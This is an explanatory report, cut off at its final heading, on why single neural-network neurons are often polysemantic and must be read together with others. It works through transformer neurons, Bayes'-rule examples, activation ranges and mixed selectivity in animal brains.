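# Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons: why one neuron's activation often has to be read together with others

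## Neurons, activations and selectivity

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs a single number, its activation. To study a network, people often start by collecting the inputs that strongly activate one neuron. The neuron is monosemantic if those inputs have something obvious in common, such as dog heads or French text, and polysemantic if they fall into groups with nothing evident in common. A polysemantic neuron's high activation does not by itself show which kind of input caused it. The activations of other neurons can often resolve this ambiguity, so an observer has to read several neurons together.

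Much of the recent research concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots. In these models, "neuron" means a single hidden unit in an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Neuroscientists have long studied a version of the same problem in nerve cells.

### What a neuron computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, typically some thousands of numbers long, for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer has two components that act on it: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back on:

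h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), unrolls the equations through all the layers to show that the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything attention and the MLPs have added so far. The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that mostly folds into the neighbouring weights. Because the contributions add up, it makes sense to ask what one neuron added.

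In the older design, a neuron has a weight vector w and a bias b, both fixed once training ends. When the residual stream holds x, the neuron's activation is

a = φ(w·x + b)

The dot product w·x is large when x points the same way as w, and b shifts the threshold. The nonlinearity φ in the original transformer was ReLU, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU neuron outputs zero unless w·x exceeds −b. GELU and Swish are smooth variants of ReLU.

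Each neuron also has an output vector, w_out, as long as the residual stream. The neuron adds a·w_out to the stream, so the input changes the scale of what it adds but not the direction. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things therefore writes in the same direction for both, and any distinction between them has to be made elsewhere in the model.

The nonlinearity φ makes single neurons worth looking at. Without it, one could rotate a layer's activations, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and have the same model with different "neurons". Because φ acts on each neuron separately, it distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions in activation space. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call these axes a privileged basis and note that what a network represents can line up with its neurons but does not have to.

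### Gated neurons

Many current models, Llama 3 and OLMo among them, use a gated neuron instead, in a version known as SwiGLU. It has two input weight vectors, and its activation is a gate term times an "up" term:

a = Swish(w_gate·x) · (w_up·x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

As before, the neuron adds a·w_out to the stream. The gate term behaves much like an old-style activation. It is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is very negative, with a shallow dip to about −0.28 in between. The up term is unbounded in both directions, so a gated neuron can have a large negative activation and subtract a multiple of its output vector from the stream. The positive and negative signs, called the neuron's two poles, can play different roles.

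Sorting a neuron's activations into two poles may still be too coarse. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) sort them by the signs of both factors, which gives four cases. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of text and use a neuron in its last layer as their worked example. The neuron's output vector nearly matches the model's vector for the word "again", while both of its input vectors point in roughly the opposite direction.

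| Gate input | Up term | Activation | Text on which this case is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | no obvious pattern |
| positive | negative | negative | the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| negative | positive | negative, damped | no obvious pattern |
| negative | negative | positive, damped | "again" is the correct next word, or a plausible one |

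The gate and the up term differ in sign in most cases, with 67.7% of the activations being positive-negative, although Gerstner and Schütze expected the signs to agree most of the time because the two input vectors are so alike. The case that explains the neuron, with both factors negative, occurs 17.34% of the time. In this case, the stream already leans towards "again" and the neuron reinforces that direction. A list of the neuron's largest positive activations, which older tools display, would have shown the top row of the table and missed this case.

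### One feature or several

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Bereska and Gavves use a stricter definition, under which a feature is a unit that cannot be broken down into simpler independent ones, and they allow for features that no human has a name for. A neuron's selectivity describes which inputs make it respond and how strongly. For a property that varies continuously, such as the angle of an edge, neuroscientists draw a tuning curve, which plots the size of the response against the value of the property.

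A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated ones. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the formula φ(w·x + b) at each place in the image. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the method that revealed the neuron's polysemanticity. The method starts from noise and adjusts the image step by step until one neuron's activation is high, while also rewarding a batch of such images for differing from each other. For unit 55, the batch contained cats, foxes and cars.

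In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They do not think it is responding to a property that cats and cars share, such as a curve or a gleam, because the images optimised to activate it contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each recognisable as itself. Optimised images are better evidence than photographs that happen to excite the neuron, since everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation.

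A neuron can respond to varied inputs without being polysemantic. Another unit in the same network responds to many kinds of ball, which look quite different, and a third responds to dog heads in any pose. Olah and colleagues call any neuron that responds to varied inputs "multifaceted" and keep "polysemantic" for those whose facets are unrelated. The word echoes "polysemy", the linguistic term for one word having several senses. They called the opposite kind of neuron "pure", but later writers settled on "monosemantic".

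Neuroscience has similar terms, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) compare with "monosemantic" and "polysemantic". The counterpart of a monosemantic neuron is the half-joking "grandmother neuron", which would respond to one's grandmother and nothing else. The nearest real example is a human nerve cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry and also to her written name. The counterpart of polysemanticity is mixed selectivity, in which a nerve cell responds to several variables of a task. The two fields describe similar phenomena but view them differently. Theoretical neuroscientists have argued that nonlinear mixed selectivity makes a population of cells more flexible, whereas language model researchers mostly regard polysemanticity as an obstacle.

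### What makes a neuron fire, and what its firing tells an observer

It is easy to run these two questions together. He and colleagues give the neuroscientists' names for them. An encoding model predicts the neural response from the features of the input. A decoding model goes the other way and predicts the features from the response. (The "encoders" and "decoders" of machine learning are something else.)

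The cat-and-car neuron does well on encoding, because a one-line description of its causes is enough to predict fairly well which new photographs will excite it. But someone who sees only that the activation is high can't tell whether the photograph showed a cat or a car. A better description wouldn't help, because the neuron itself responds to both. The reverse is also possible. A neuron might fire on a tenth of all French passages, for reasons nobody has worked out, and on nothing else. Nobody could predict which French passages will make it fire, but whenever it fires, the text is French.

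In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) measured how well a single neuron's activation can identify JavaScript code. They took a collection of source code in six programming languages and ranked its functions by the activation of one neuron in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. They then selected as many top-ranked functions as there were JavaScript functions in the collection, and computed the selection's F1 score, which is 1 only if it contains all the JavaScript and nothing else. One neuron in layer 16 scored 0.98, matching the result of asking the whole model to name the language. Another neuron in the same layer, whose top selections were mostly PHP, scored 0.09, compared with 0.06 for chance.

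So although JavaScript can excite both neurons, a high activation is nearly conclusive evidence of JavaScript for one and nearly worthless as evidence for the other. The 0.98 holds only for this pool, which is all code, so it doesn't establish what a high activation would mean in a cookery blog.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines monosemanticity in terms of decoding, the relation that leads from a neuron back to concepts. A neuron is monosemantic when this relation concentrates on one concept. If each concept has a single neuron, no two concepts can share one, so there must be at least as many neurons as concepts. In a network with more concepts than neurons, some concepts must share a neuron, and the idea of superposition addresses this case.

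### What counts as one concept

Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on how broadly the concept is defined. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the concept is mammals and polysemantic if the concepts are species. Either way, a high activation is good evidence for "mammal" and poor evidence for "cat". The PHP-leaning neuron may be a similar case, because it prefers web-oriented languages in general. It might count as a monosemantic "web code" neuron that is useless for finding JavaScript.

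Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. This definition excludes "cat face or car front" as a concept invented to preserve a theory, or at least makes it look contrived. Both "mammal" and "cat" meet the definition, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

A neuron that fires on every occurrence of "bank", whether the text is about money or rivers, looks polysemantic if we sort its activations by meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that such a neuron represents one thing, the word form, and should not count as evidence that the network has stored several concepts in one unit. The same confusion affects sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to split a layer's activations into single features. Of their learned units that are active on words with several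 senses, 18 to 36% were monosemantic for the word form and not for a concept.

Whether a neuron is judged monosemantic also depends on how many images are examined. Dravid and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge neurons in image models from the images that activated them most strongly, and varied the number of images from 2 to 50. The more images it saw, the fewer neurons it judged monosemantic. This is expected, because each extra image is another chance to find an exception. Their instructions also told GPT-5.4 to accept a shared texture or curve as a single feature even when the objects differed, which is defensible but not the only possible criterion.

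### Response and effect

For Barez and colleagues, a neuron for a concept must affect the model's output as well as respond to the concept. Their example is a neuron for "blue". Its activation is large and positive at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing the activation by hand shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related things. Similarly, they define a neuron as polysemantic if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and intervening on it affects the behaviour associated with both.

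The same neuron can be polysemantic under one kind of definition and not the other. For example, a neuron might fire on both cats and cars, while changing its activation affects how the model handles cats but not cars. This neuron is polysemantic if the term is defined by what a neuron responds to, but not under the causal definition of Barez and colleagues. The causal definition also requires more evidence, because finding inputs that activate a neuron, however many, can't show that the model uses its output.

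The output vector offers a partial check that needs no experiment. In an earlier paper, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions that neurons read with the directions they write. Some neurons add more of what they detect ("enrichment"), some remove it ("depletion"), and others write in a direction unrelated to their input. For this last group, knowing exactly what makes the neuron fire does little to explain what it is for.

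In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) classify a neuron by its computational role, which they work out by tracing the neurons that drive it and the neurons that use its output. They treat the similarity of the texts that excite it as secondary, because responses that look unrelated may serve one computation. That may well be right for many neurons, but it means counting a neuron's roles rather than the kinds of text it fires on. A neuron with one role can still fire on two kinds of text that an observer could not tell apart using only its activation.

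## Why one activation value does not identify its cause

When two kinds of input can make a neuron fire, an observer who sees only the activation has to guess which kind was present. How accurate that guess can be depends partly on how strongly each kind drives the neuron. It also depends on how common each kind is in the data, which can change while the neuron stays the same.

### Bayes' rule for a single neuron

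Suppose a neuron responds to two features, A and B, that never occur in the same input. For simplicity, the neuron either fires or doesn't. It fires with probability 0.9 if the input contains A or B, and 0.001 if it contains neither. In the first corpus (collection of inputs), one input in 1,000 contains A and one in 10,000 contains B.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that A is present when the neuron fires:

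P(A | fires) = P(fires | A)·P(A) / [P(fires | A)·P(A) + P(fires | B)·P(B) + P(fires | neither)·P(neither)]

= 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00009 + 0.000999) ≈ 0.45

The same calculation gives 0.05 for B and 0.50 for neither. The table shows this as counts over ten million inputs and includes a second corpus in which B is a hundred times more common.

| Input contains | First corpus: inputs | First corpus: firings | Share of firings | Second corpus: inputs | Second corpus: firings | Share of firings |
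|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.45 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.08 |
| B | 1,000 | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.83 |
| neither | 9,989,000 | 9,989 | 0.50 | 9,890,000 | 9,890 | 0.09 |

In the first corpus, half of the firings come from inputs with neither feature. The neuron fires on only one in a thousand of these inputs, but they outnumber inputs containing A by about a thousand to one. So a small misfire rate matters when the feature is rare. Even if B never occurred, the misfire rate would have to fall below about 1 in 21,000 for a firing to indicate A with 95% probability.

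In the second corpus, the probability that B caused a given firing is 0.83, and the probability that A did has dropped to 0.08. Someone who learned from the first corpus to interpret this neuron's firing as A would be wrong about most firings in the second.

The reason is clearest when the rule compares A with B directly:

P(A | fires) / P(B | fires) = [P(fires | A) / P(fires | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

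The first bracket is a likelihood ratio that measures how far the neuron's firing favours A over B. Here it is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the firing does not help distinguish A from B, and which is more likely depends only on how often each occurs.

### Base rates in practice

A test set can make a neuron look more specific to one feature than it is. If half of the test inputs contained A and the other half contained neither feature, 99.9% of this neuron's firings would be on A, compared with 45% in the first corpus.

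A neuron can activate on almost every picture of a concept and still be weak evidence that the concept is present. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) labeled 64 neurons of an image network and checked the labels on pictures from Google Images. It counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the matching pictures activated the neuron, and 32 neurons passed. One of these neurons, labeled "snowy mountain", activated on 95% of snowy mountain pictures but also on 52.57% of other pictures. It was therefore only 1.8 times as likely to activate on a snowy mountain picture as on another picture. If one picture in a hundred showed a snowy mountain, an activation would raise the probability that a picture shows one from 1% to 1.8%.

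A second neuron, labeled "snow, mountain", activated on fewer of its matching pictures (80%), yet its activation is slightly better evidence of a match because it activated on only 39.55% of the others. For 29 of the 32 neurons, a statistical test confirmed that matching pictures produced stronger responses, but with enough pictures such a test can detect a difference between two distributions that overlap almost completely.

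In language models, how often a particular cause activates a neuron can vary a lot between kinds of text. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, more rarely, to tornadoes. How rare the tornado response looks must depend on the text, and someone who tested the neuron on storm reports might take it for a tornado neuron. This is one reason a neuron's description can change with the dataset.

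### What a second neuron adds

A second neuron in this example fires with probability 0.9 on inputs that contain B and 0.01 on all others. By itself it is a poor B detector, because B is so rare in the first corpus that only 0.9% of this neuron's firings are on B, compared with 5% for the first neuron.

If both neurons fire, though, B is present with probability 0.81. The first neuron fires on 19,889 inputs, of which 9,000 contain A, 900 contain B and 9,989 contain neither. The second neuron also fires on about 90 of the inputs with A, 810 of those with B and 100 of those with neither. Both neurons therefore fire on about 1,000 inputs, and 810 of these contain B.

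If the first neuron fires and the second stays silent, the probability of B drops from 0.05 to 0.005, so silence is informative too. But it barely helps distinguish A from neither A nor B, whose probabilities are now 0.47 and 0.52. Distinguishing those two would require a third neuron with different selectivity.

The calculation assumes that the two neurons are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether the input contains A, B or neither, knowing whether one neuron fires doesn't help us predict whether the other does. Suppose instead that the second neuron fires every time the first one misfires on an input with neither feature. Its overall misfire rate could still be 0.01, but the probability of B when both neurons fire would be only 0.07, so reading both neurons would not be much better than reading one.

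Information theory has a general measure of what the second neuron contributes, the conditional mutual information:

I(F; a₂ | a₁) = H(F | a₁) − H(F | a₁, a₂)

F stands for what is in the input (here A, B or neither), and a₁ and a₂ are the activations of two neurons. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. H(F | a₁) is the average uncertainty about F that remains once a₁ is known. The conditional mutual information, H(F | a₁) − H(F | a₁, a₂), is the average amount of that uncertainty that a₂ removes. It is zero if the second neuron is an exact copy of the first, however informative the first is. One activation is enough when H(F | a₁) is close to zero. Otherwise, a second neuron helps only if the conditional mutual information is positive.

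In the example, 1.22 bits of uncertainty remain after the first neuron fires, and reading the second removes 0.19 bits on average. The second neuron can raise the probability of B from 0.05 to 0.81, but the average gain is modest because the neuron fires on only about 5% of these inputs. When it doesn't fire, the cause is about equally likely to be A or neither A nor B.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) also uses information theory to score how selective single neurons are for single concepts, in models that work on tables of data. Such a score can find neurons that are informative by themselves, but it wouldn't show how much a neuron adds to the information its neighbours already provide. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats joint firing as the overlap between the regions of input space where each neuron is active.

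Neuroscientists who study populations of nerve cells also assume that nobody can read information unambiguously from one cell's firing rate, according to *Revisiting Persistent Neuronal Activity During Covert Spatial Attention* (Amengual and Ben Hamed, 2021).

### Strong and weak activations

Real activations are numbers, and their size carries information that "fires" and "silent" throw away. Bayes' rule works as before, with the likelihood ratio now depending on the activation a. Suppose a feature produces activations with mean μ₁, everything else produces activations with mean μ₀, and both follow normal distributions with standard deviation σ. The likelihood ratio in favour of the feature is then

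exp[ (μ₁ − μ₀)·(a − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2) / σ² ]

Suppose a neuron's activation a is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and its mean is μ₁ when a feature is present and μ₀ when it is absent. If μ₁ is larger than μ₀, the odds that the feature is present grow exponentially with a. For a feature present in one input in 1,000, with μ₀ = 0, μ₁ = 4 and σ = 1, the probability that the feature is present is 0.05 at an activation of 3, 0.75 at 4 and 0.994 at 5.

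Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in the Transformer Circuits Thread, used a sparse autoencoder to study a small language model. One of the autoencoder's learned units, called latents, responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. It made up 25% of the tokens on which the latent was barely active and 98% of those on which its activation exceeded 5.

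Strong activations also remain more reliable evidence of Arabic when the data change. If Arabic were ten times rarer and the latent otherwise behaved the same, then by Bayes' rule the 81% would fall to about 30%, but the 98% for strong activations would fall only to about 83%.

In this case, no activation threshold would have made any of the model's own neurons a reliable sign of Arabic. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the Arabic latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounted for only a small part of its activity. Bricken and colleagues checked the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly and found only one Arabic example across all the neurons.

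A single neuron can also respond to a more varied set of images when its activation is weak than when it is strong. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to curves at a particular angle. Cammarata sampled equal numbers of images from successive bands of activation, then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The images in the strongest bands were reliably curves, while the weak bands contained a mix of curves, flawed curves and images in which he saw no curve. Some of these last images contained faint curves that he had missed.

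Sampling equally from each activation band hides how rare strong activations are. The neuron fires in 11% of cases, usually weakly. Strong activations are so rare that most images with curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. Weighting each image by the activation it causes gives the strong cases more influence, and curves and flawed curves then account for 55% of the total activation. Strong activation is therefore good evidence of a curve, but this describes only a small part of the neuron's behavior.

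A weak activation can also be a response to something other than the neuron's main subject. In CLIP, a network that matches images with text, one neuron responds to Donald Trump. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, it also responds weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Cammarata with finding that some neurons behave in distinctly different ways at medium and strong activations. A description based only on such a neuron's strongest examples would miss how it behaves at medium activations.

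Not knowing what caused a weak activation would matter less if models hardly used weak activations. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks ("experts") on each token. They kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 2.9%.

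That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23. For the same rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. For some models, then, setting aside the weaker activations removes much less than nine tenths of the neurons. The cut-off also depends on the other neurons' activations on the same token, so the same activation value might be kept on one token and dropped on another.

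### When strength misleads

The normal-distribution argument holds only if the feature's activations have a higher mean than the background's and at least as large a standard deviation. Suppose the feature's mean stays at 4 and its standard deviation at 1, but the background has a standard deviation of 2. The evidence for the feature then peaks at an activation of about 5.3 and weakens above that. An activation of 10 is about 120 times more likely under the background than under the feature, because the background's wider spread makes such extreme values more likely.

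The strength of an activation also doesn't identify its cause when a neuron adds two features together, because one value can't determine both features' strengths. Let a = f₁ + 2·f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the strengths of the two features, each between 0 and 10. An activation of 6 could come from a strong first feature (f₁ = 6, f₂ = 0), a weak second feature (f₁ = 0, f₂ = 3), or a mixture such as f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 2.

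A high enough activation shows that a feature is present, but the threshold is higher for f₁ than for f₂. Above 10, f₂ must be present, because f₁ alone can't push the activation that high. f₁ must also be present above 20, because f₂ alone can produce any value up to 20. At 10 or below, either feature could be absent. A second neuron that computed f₁ + f₂ would make it possible to recover both values. Subtracting its activation from the first neuron's gives f₂, and subtracting f₂ from the second neuron's activation gives f₁.

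### Reading an activation by its range

A more ambitious approach assigns a different range of activations to each concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B on datasets of labelled text, such as news articles sorted into world, sport, business and science/technology. The paper uses "neurons" to mean components of a layer's hidden-state vector, whereas this report means MLP neurons, but the problem of interpreting a single activation value is the same.

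For each component and each concept, they recorded the values that texts about the concept produced. These were close to normally distributed. They then assigned the concept the range

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those values. By their estimate the range covers about 98.8% of the concept's values.

The experiment tested the ranges by trying to make a model fail on one target concept while leaving the others intact. One method set selected components to zero on every input. The other set a selected component to zero only when its value lay inside the target's range. Both methods acted on the next-to-last layer, with 30% of the components selected in Llama and 50% in the other two models. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

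| Model and dataset | Target concept, always zeroed | Target concept, zeroed in range | Other concepts, always zeroed | Other concepts, zeroed in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
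| Llama, encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

The ranges carry information. Zeroing only within them hurt the target about as much as constant zeroing and did less damage to the other concepts. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. On the news task, perplexity (lower is better) rose from 7.0 in the untouched model to 12.8 with constant zeroing and 8.0 with ranges. BERT was resistant to both methods, losing at most 29 points on the target and none on the other concepts.

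But in Llama the other concepts still lost 48 to 66 points, which is hard to reconcile with each range belonging to one concept. The paper's abstract describes the distributions as having "minimal overlap", but the figures in its appendix vary widely. For BERT on encyclopedia topics, 86% of the pairwise overlaps between concepts were below 25%. For Llama on emotions, only 4% were that low and 42% were above 75%. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges do not fully separate the concepts. They show one GPT-2 component whose values for the different classes are partly separable and another whose values overlap completely.

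The width of the ranges explains some of this. Two ranges of ±2.5 standard deviations overlap unless their means differ by at least five standard deviations. With normal distributions of equal width whose means are two standard deviations apart, 69% of the second concept's values fall inside the first concept's range. A concept's range shows where its values usually lie, but identifying the concept from a value also requires knowing which other concepts produce that value and how often. Even then, an interpretation that works among four kinds of news article may fail on other text, such as a recipe.

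### When one value is enough

One activation is sometimes enough to identify its cause, most simply when the neuron has one dominant cause. By Bayes' rule, this means that one feature's frequency, multiplied by its probability of firing the neuron, must far exceed the sum of the same product over all other causes. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in current networks can be understood individually. If he is right, this case may be common, but a neuron whose main feature is rare can still fire too often without that feature to be good evidence of it.

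An observer may also know enough about the inputs to rule out the other causes. Activation of the JavaScript neuron that Dravid and colleagues tested is nearly conclusive evidence of JavaScript for someone who knows that every input is source code in one of six languages. That knowledge may no longer apply if the inputs change.

A high threshold can exclude the other causes too, but it misses many real cases. In the normal-distribution example with equal spreads, 99.8% of activations above 5 come from the feature, but 84% of the feature's occurrences fall below 5. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* discusses this trade-off for a "code error" latent that also fires on many other things. A higher threshold would remove false alarms but miss some errors. That may be fine for collecting clear examples, but it is unsuitable for a monitor that is supposed to catch every error.

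Whether one neuron's activation is enough can depend on how much the observer wants to know. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's activation may be enough to show that the model is leaning towards "John", but the observer has to read other neurons to tell which John it is.

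## Mixed selectivity in the brain

In the Bayes' rule example, features A and B drove the neuron equally in both corpora, and only their frequencies changed. Many nerve cells are harder to interpret because their tuning itself changes with the situation. A picture that excites a cell during one task may leave it silent during another. Even with a perfect tuning curve from one task, an observer can't interpret the cell's response without knowing which task the animal is doing.

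### Pure, linear and nonlinear mixing

Suppose an experimenter varies a stimulus s and a context c, each of which can be 0 or 1. A cell's average firing rate in the four combinations then follows the formula

r = β0 + β1·s + β2·c + β12·s·c

Here β0 is the rate when s and c are both 0, β1 is the effect of the stimulus in context 0, and β2 is the effect of the context when the stimulus is 0. The interaction coefficient β12 measures how much the effect of the stimulus changes when the context changes. A cell has

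- pure selectivity if only one of β1 and β2 is nonzero and β12 is zero;
- linear mixed selectivity if β1 and β2 are both nonzero and β12 is zero;
- nonlinear mixed selectivity if β12 is nonzero.

Because firing rates are noisy, researchers need a statistical test to decide which coefficients are nonzero. In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) recommend checking whether the product term improves predictions on data left out of the fit. Other groups use an analysis of variance and look for a significant interaction.

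The table gives the rates, in spikes per second, of four invented cells.

| Cell | Formula | s=0, c=0 | s=1, c=0 | s=0, c=1 | s=1, c=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 5 + 10s | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Linear mixed | 5 + 10s + 10c | 5 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Nonlinear mixed, reversing | 5 + 10s + 10c − 20sc | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Nonlinear mixed, one combination | 5 + 20sc | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

A rate of 15 from the pure cell always means stimulus 1. The same rate from the linear mixed cell or the reversing cell means stimulus 1 in context 0 and stimulus 0 in context 1. A second cell that signals the context would resolve the ambiguity in both cases. An observer can subtract the context's contribution from the linear mixed cell's rate, and a higher rate then always indicates stimulus 1. Subtraction doesn't work for the reversing cell, because a higher rate indicates stimulus 1 in one context and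 stimulus 0 in the other, so the observer has to use the context to decide which stimulus a higher rate indicates.

A strong response from a cell with nonlinear mixing can be unambiguous. When the last cell in the table fires at 25, that rate identifies both the stimulus and the context. Only the cell's low rate is ambiguous, because it has three possible causes.

These labels depend on the experimenter's choice of variables, much as the label "monosemantic" depends on how broadly one defines a concept. Tye and colleagues give the example of a cell that responds to both written and spoken praise. It has linear mixed selectivity if the experimenter treats written and spoken praise as separate variables, and pure selectivity if the variable is the total amount of praise.

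### Why a weighted sum cannot compute "one but not both"

Mice learn what is safe to eat from the breath of other mice. Tye and colleagues imagine a mouse that smells either banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath and later finds one of the two fruits. It should eat if the fruit matches the smell. Let c be the smell and s the fruit, with 0 for banana and 1 for strawberry. A cell that signals a mismatch has to compute the exclusive-or (XOR) of s and c, firing when exactly one of them is 1.

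A linear readout is a downstream cell that adds up its inputs with fixed weights and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. It can't compute this XOR from cells with pure or linear mixed selectivity for s and c, however many there are. For any input cell without an interaction term, the rates in the two mismatch conditions add up to 2β0 + β1 + β2, and so do the rates in the two match conditions. The weighted total over many such cells also has equal sums for the two pairs of conditions. But to compute XOR, the total would have to exceed the threshold in both mismatch conditions and in neither match condition, which would make the mismatch sum larger.

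Adding one cell whose rate is s·c solves the problem, because

XOR = s + c − 2sc

which equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four columns of the table. Any cell with a nonzero β12 would do as well as one that computes s·c exactly, since the weights on the pure cells can cancel its other terms. A match detector needs only the opposite signs.

### Dimensionality

The argument can also be made geometrically, by treating each condition as a point whose coordinates are the firing rates of all the cells. The dimensionality of the population's responses is the number of axes needed to locate all the points, which can be much smaller than the number of cells.

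Tye and colleagues consider three cells. If their rates are c, s and 1 − s, the four conditions form a rectangle in three-dimensional space. Replacing the third cell with a linear mixed one, 1 − (s + c)/2, tilts the figure but leaves it flat. Replacing it with 1 − s·c moves one corner out of the plane, so the four points form a tetrahedron. A linear readout divides this space with a plane, which can separate any corners of a tetrahedron from the rest but cannot separate two opposite corners of a rectangle from the other two.

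With two binary variables, there are 16 ways of dividing the four conditions into "fire" and "don't fire". A linear readout of pure cells can make 14 of them, all except XOR and its opposite. With three variables it can make 104 out of 256, and with four it can make 1,882 out of 65,536, or less than 3%. If nonlinear mixed cells give every condition its own dimension, a linear readout can make all of these divisions. This requires a variety of mixed cells, because copies of one cell together add only one dimension.

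The drawback is that the number of conditions doubles with every binary variable. Twenty variables have about a million combinations, and giving each combination its own dimension would take at least about that many cells. If the variables were split evenly between two separate tasks, about 2,000 cells would be enough. Tye and colleagues propose that brain rhythms and chemical signals select which variables the cells mix at any moment.

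### Monkeys remembering two objects

An influential 2013 analysis tested for high dimensionality in the activity of 237 cells from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two of four objects, one after the other, and had to remember both and their order. In the recognition task, it then watched a second sequence and released a bar if the sequences matched. In the recall task, it then saw three objects and had to look at the two it remembered, in order. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions. One cell responded mainly to either of two objects when it came second, but only in the recall task and only if a particular object had come first.

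A decoder that read all the cells could identify the task and each object with nearly 100% accuracy. The researchers then added noise to remove the cells' classical selectivity, meaning any difference in a cell's average rate between, say, recall and recognition. The noise preserved differences between individual conditions, and the decoder could still identify the task. Its accuracy was at chance early in the trial, but rose as the monkey had more to remember. Accuracy also improved with the number of cells.

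The reversing cell in the table shows how this is possible. Its average rate is 10 for both stimuli, so a standard test would find no selectivity for the stimulus. But someone who knows both the cell's rate and the context can identify the stimulus without error.

To estimate dimensionality, the researchers counted how many ways of splitting the conditions into two groups a linear readout could learn. The prefrontal responses reached the maximum of 24 dimensions, while simulated cells with pure selectivity and similar noise stayed below 8. These results rely partly on reconstructed populations. The researchers combined cells from different recording sessions, and for larger populations they created extra cells by relabelling the objects in real cells' data.

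The analysis also linked dimensionality to behaviour. For the 121 cells recorded over enough error trials to analyse, dimensionality in the recall task was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. The decoder identified both objects equally well on correct and error trials, so the monkeys' mistakes did not come from a loss of information about the objects. When the researchers subtracted the nonlinear part of each cell's response, the difference between correct and error trials almost disappeared. This links the mistakes to nonlinear mixing in particular, but the evidence is correlational. A lapse of attention, for example, might have disrupted both the mixing and the behaviour.

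### Mice solving an exclusive-or

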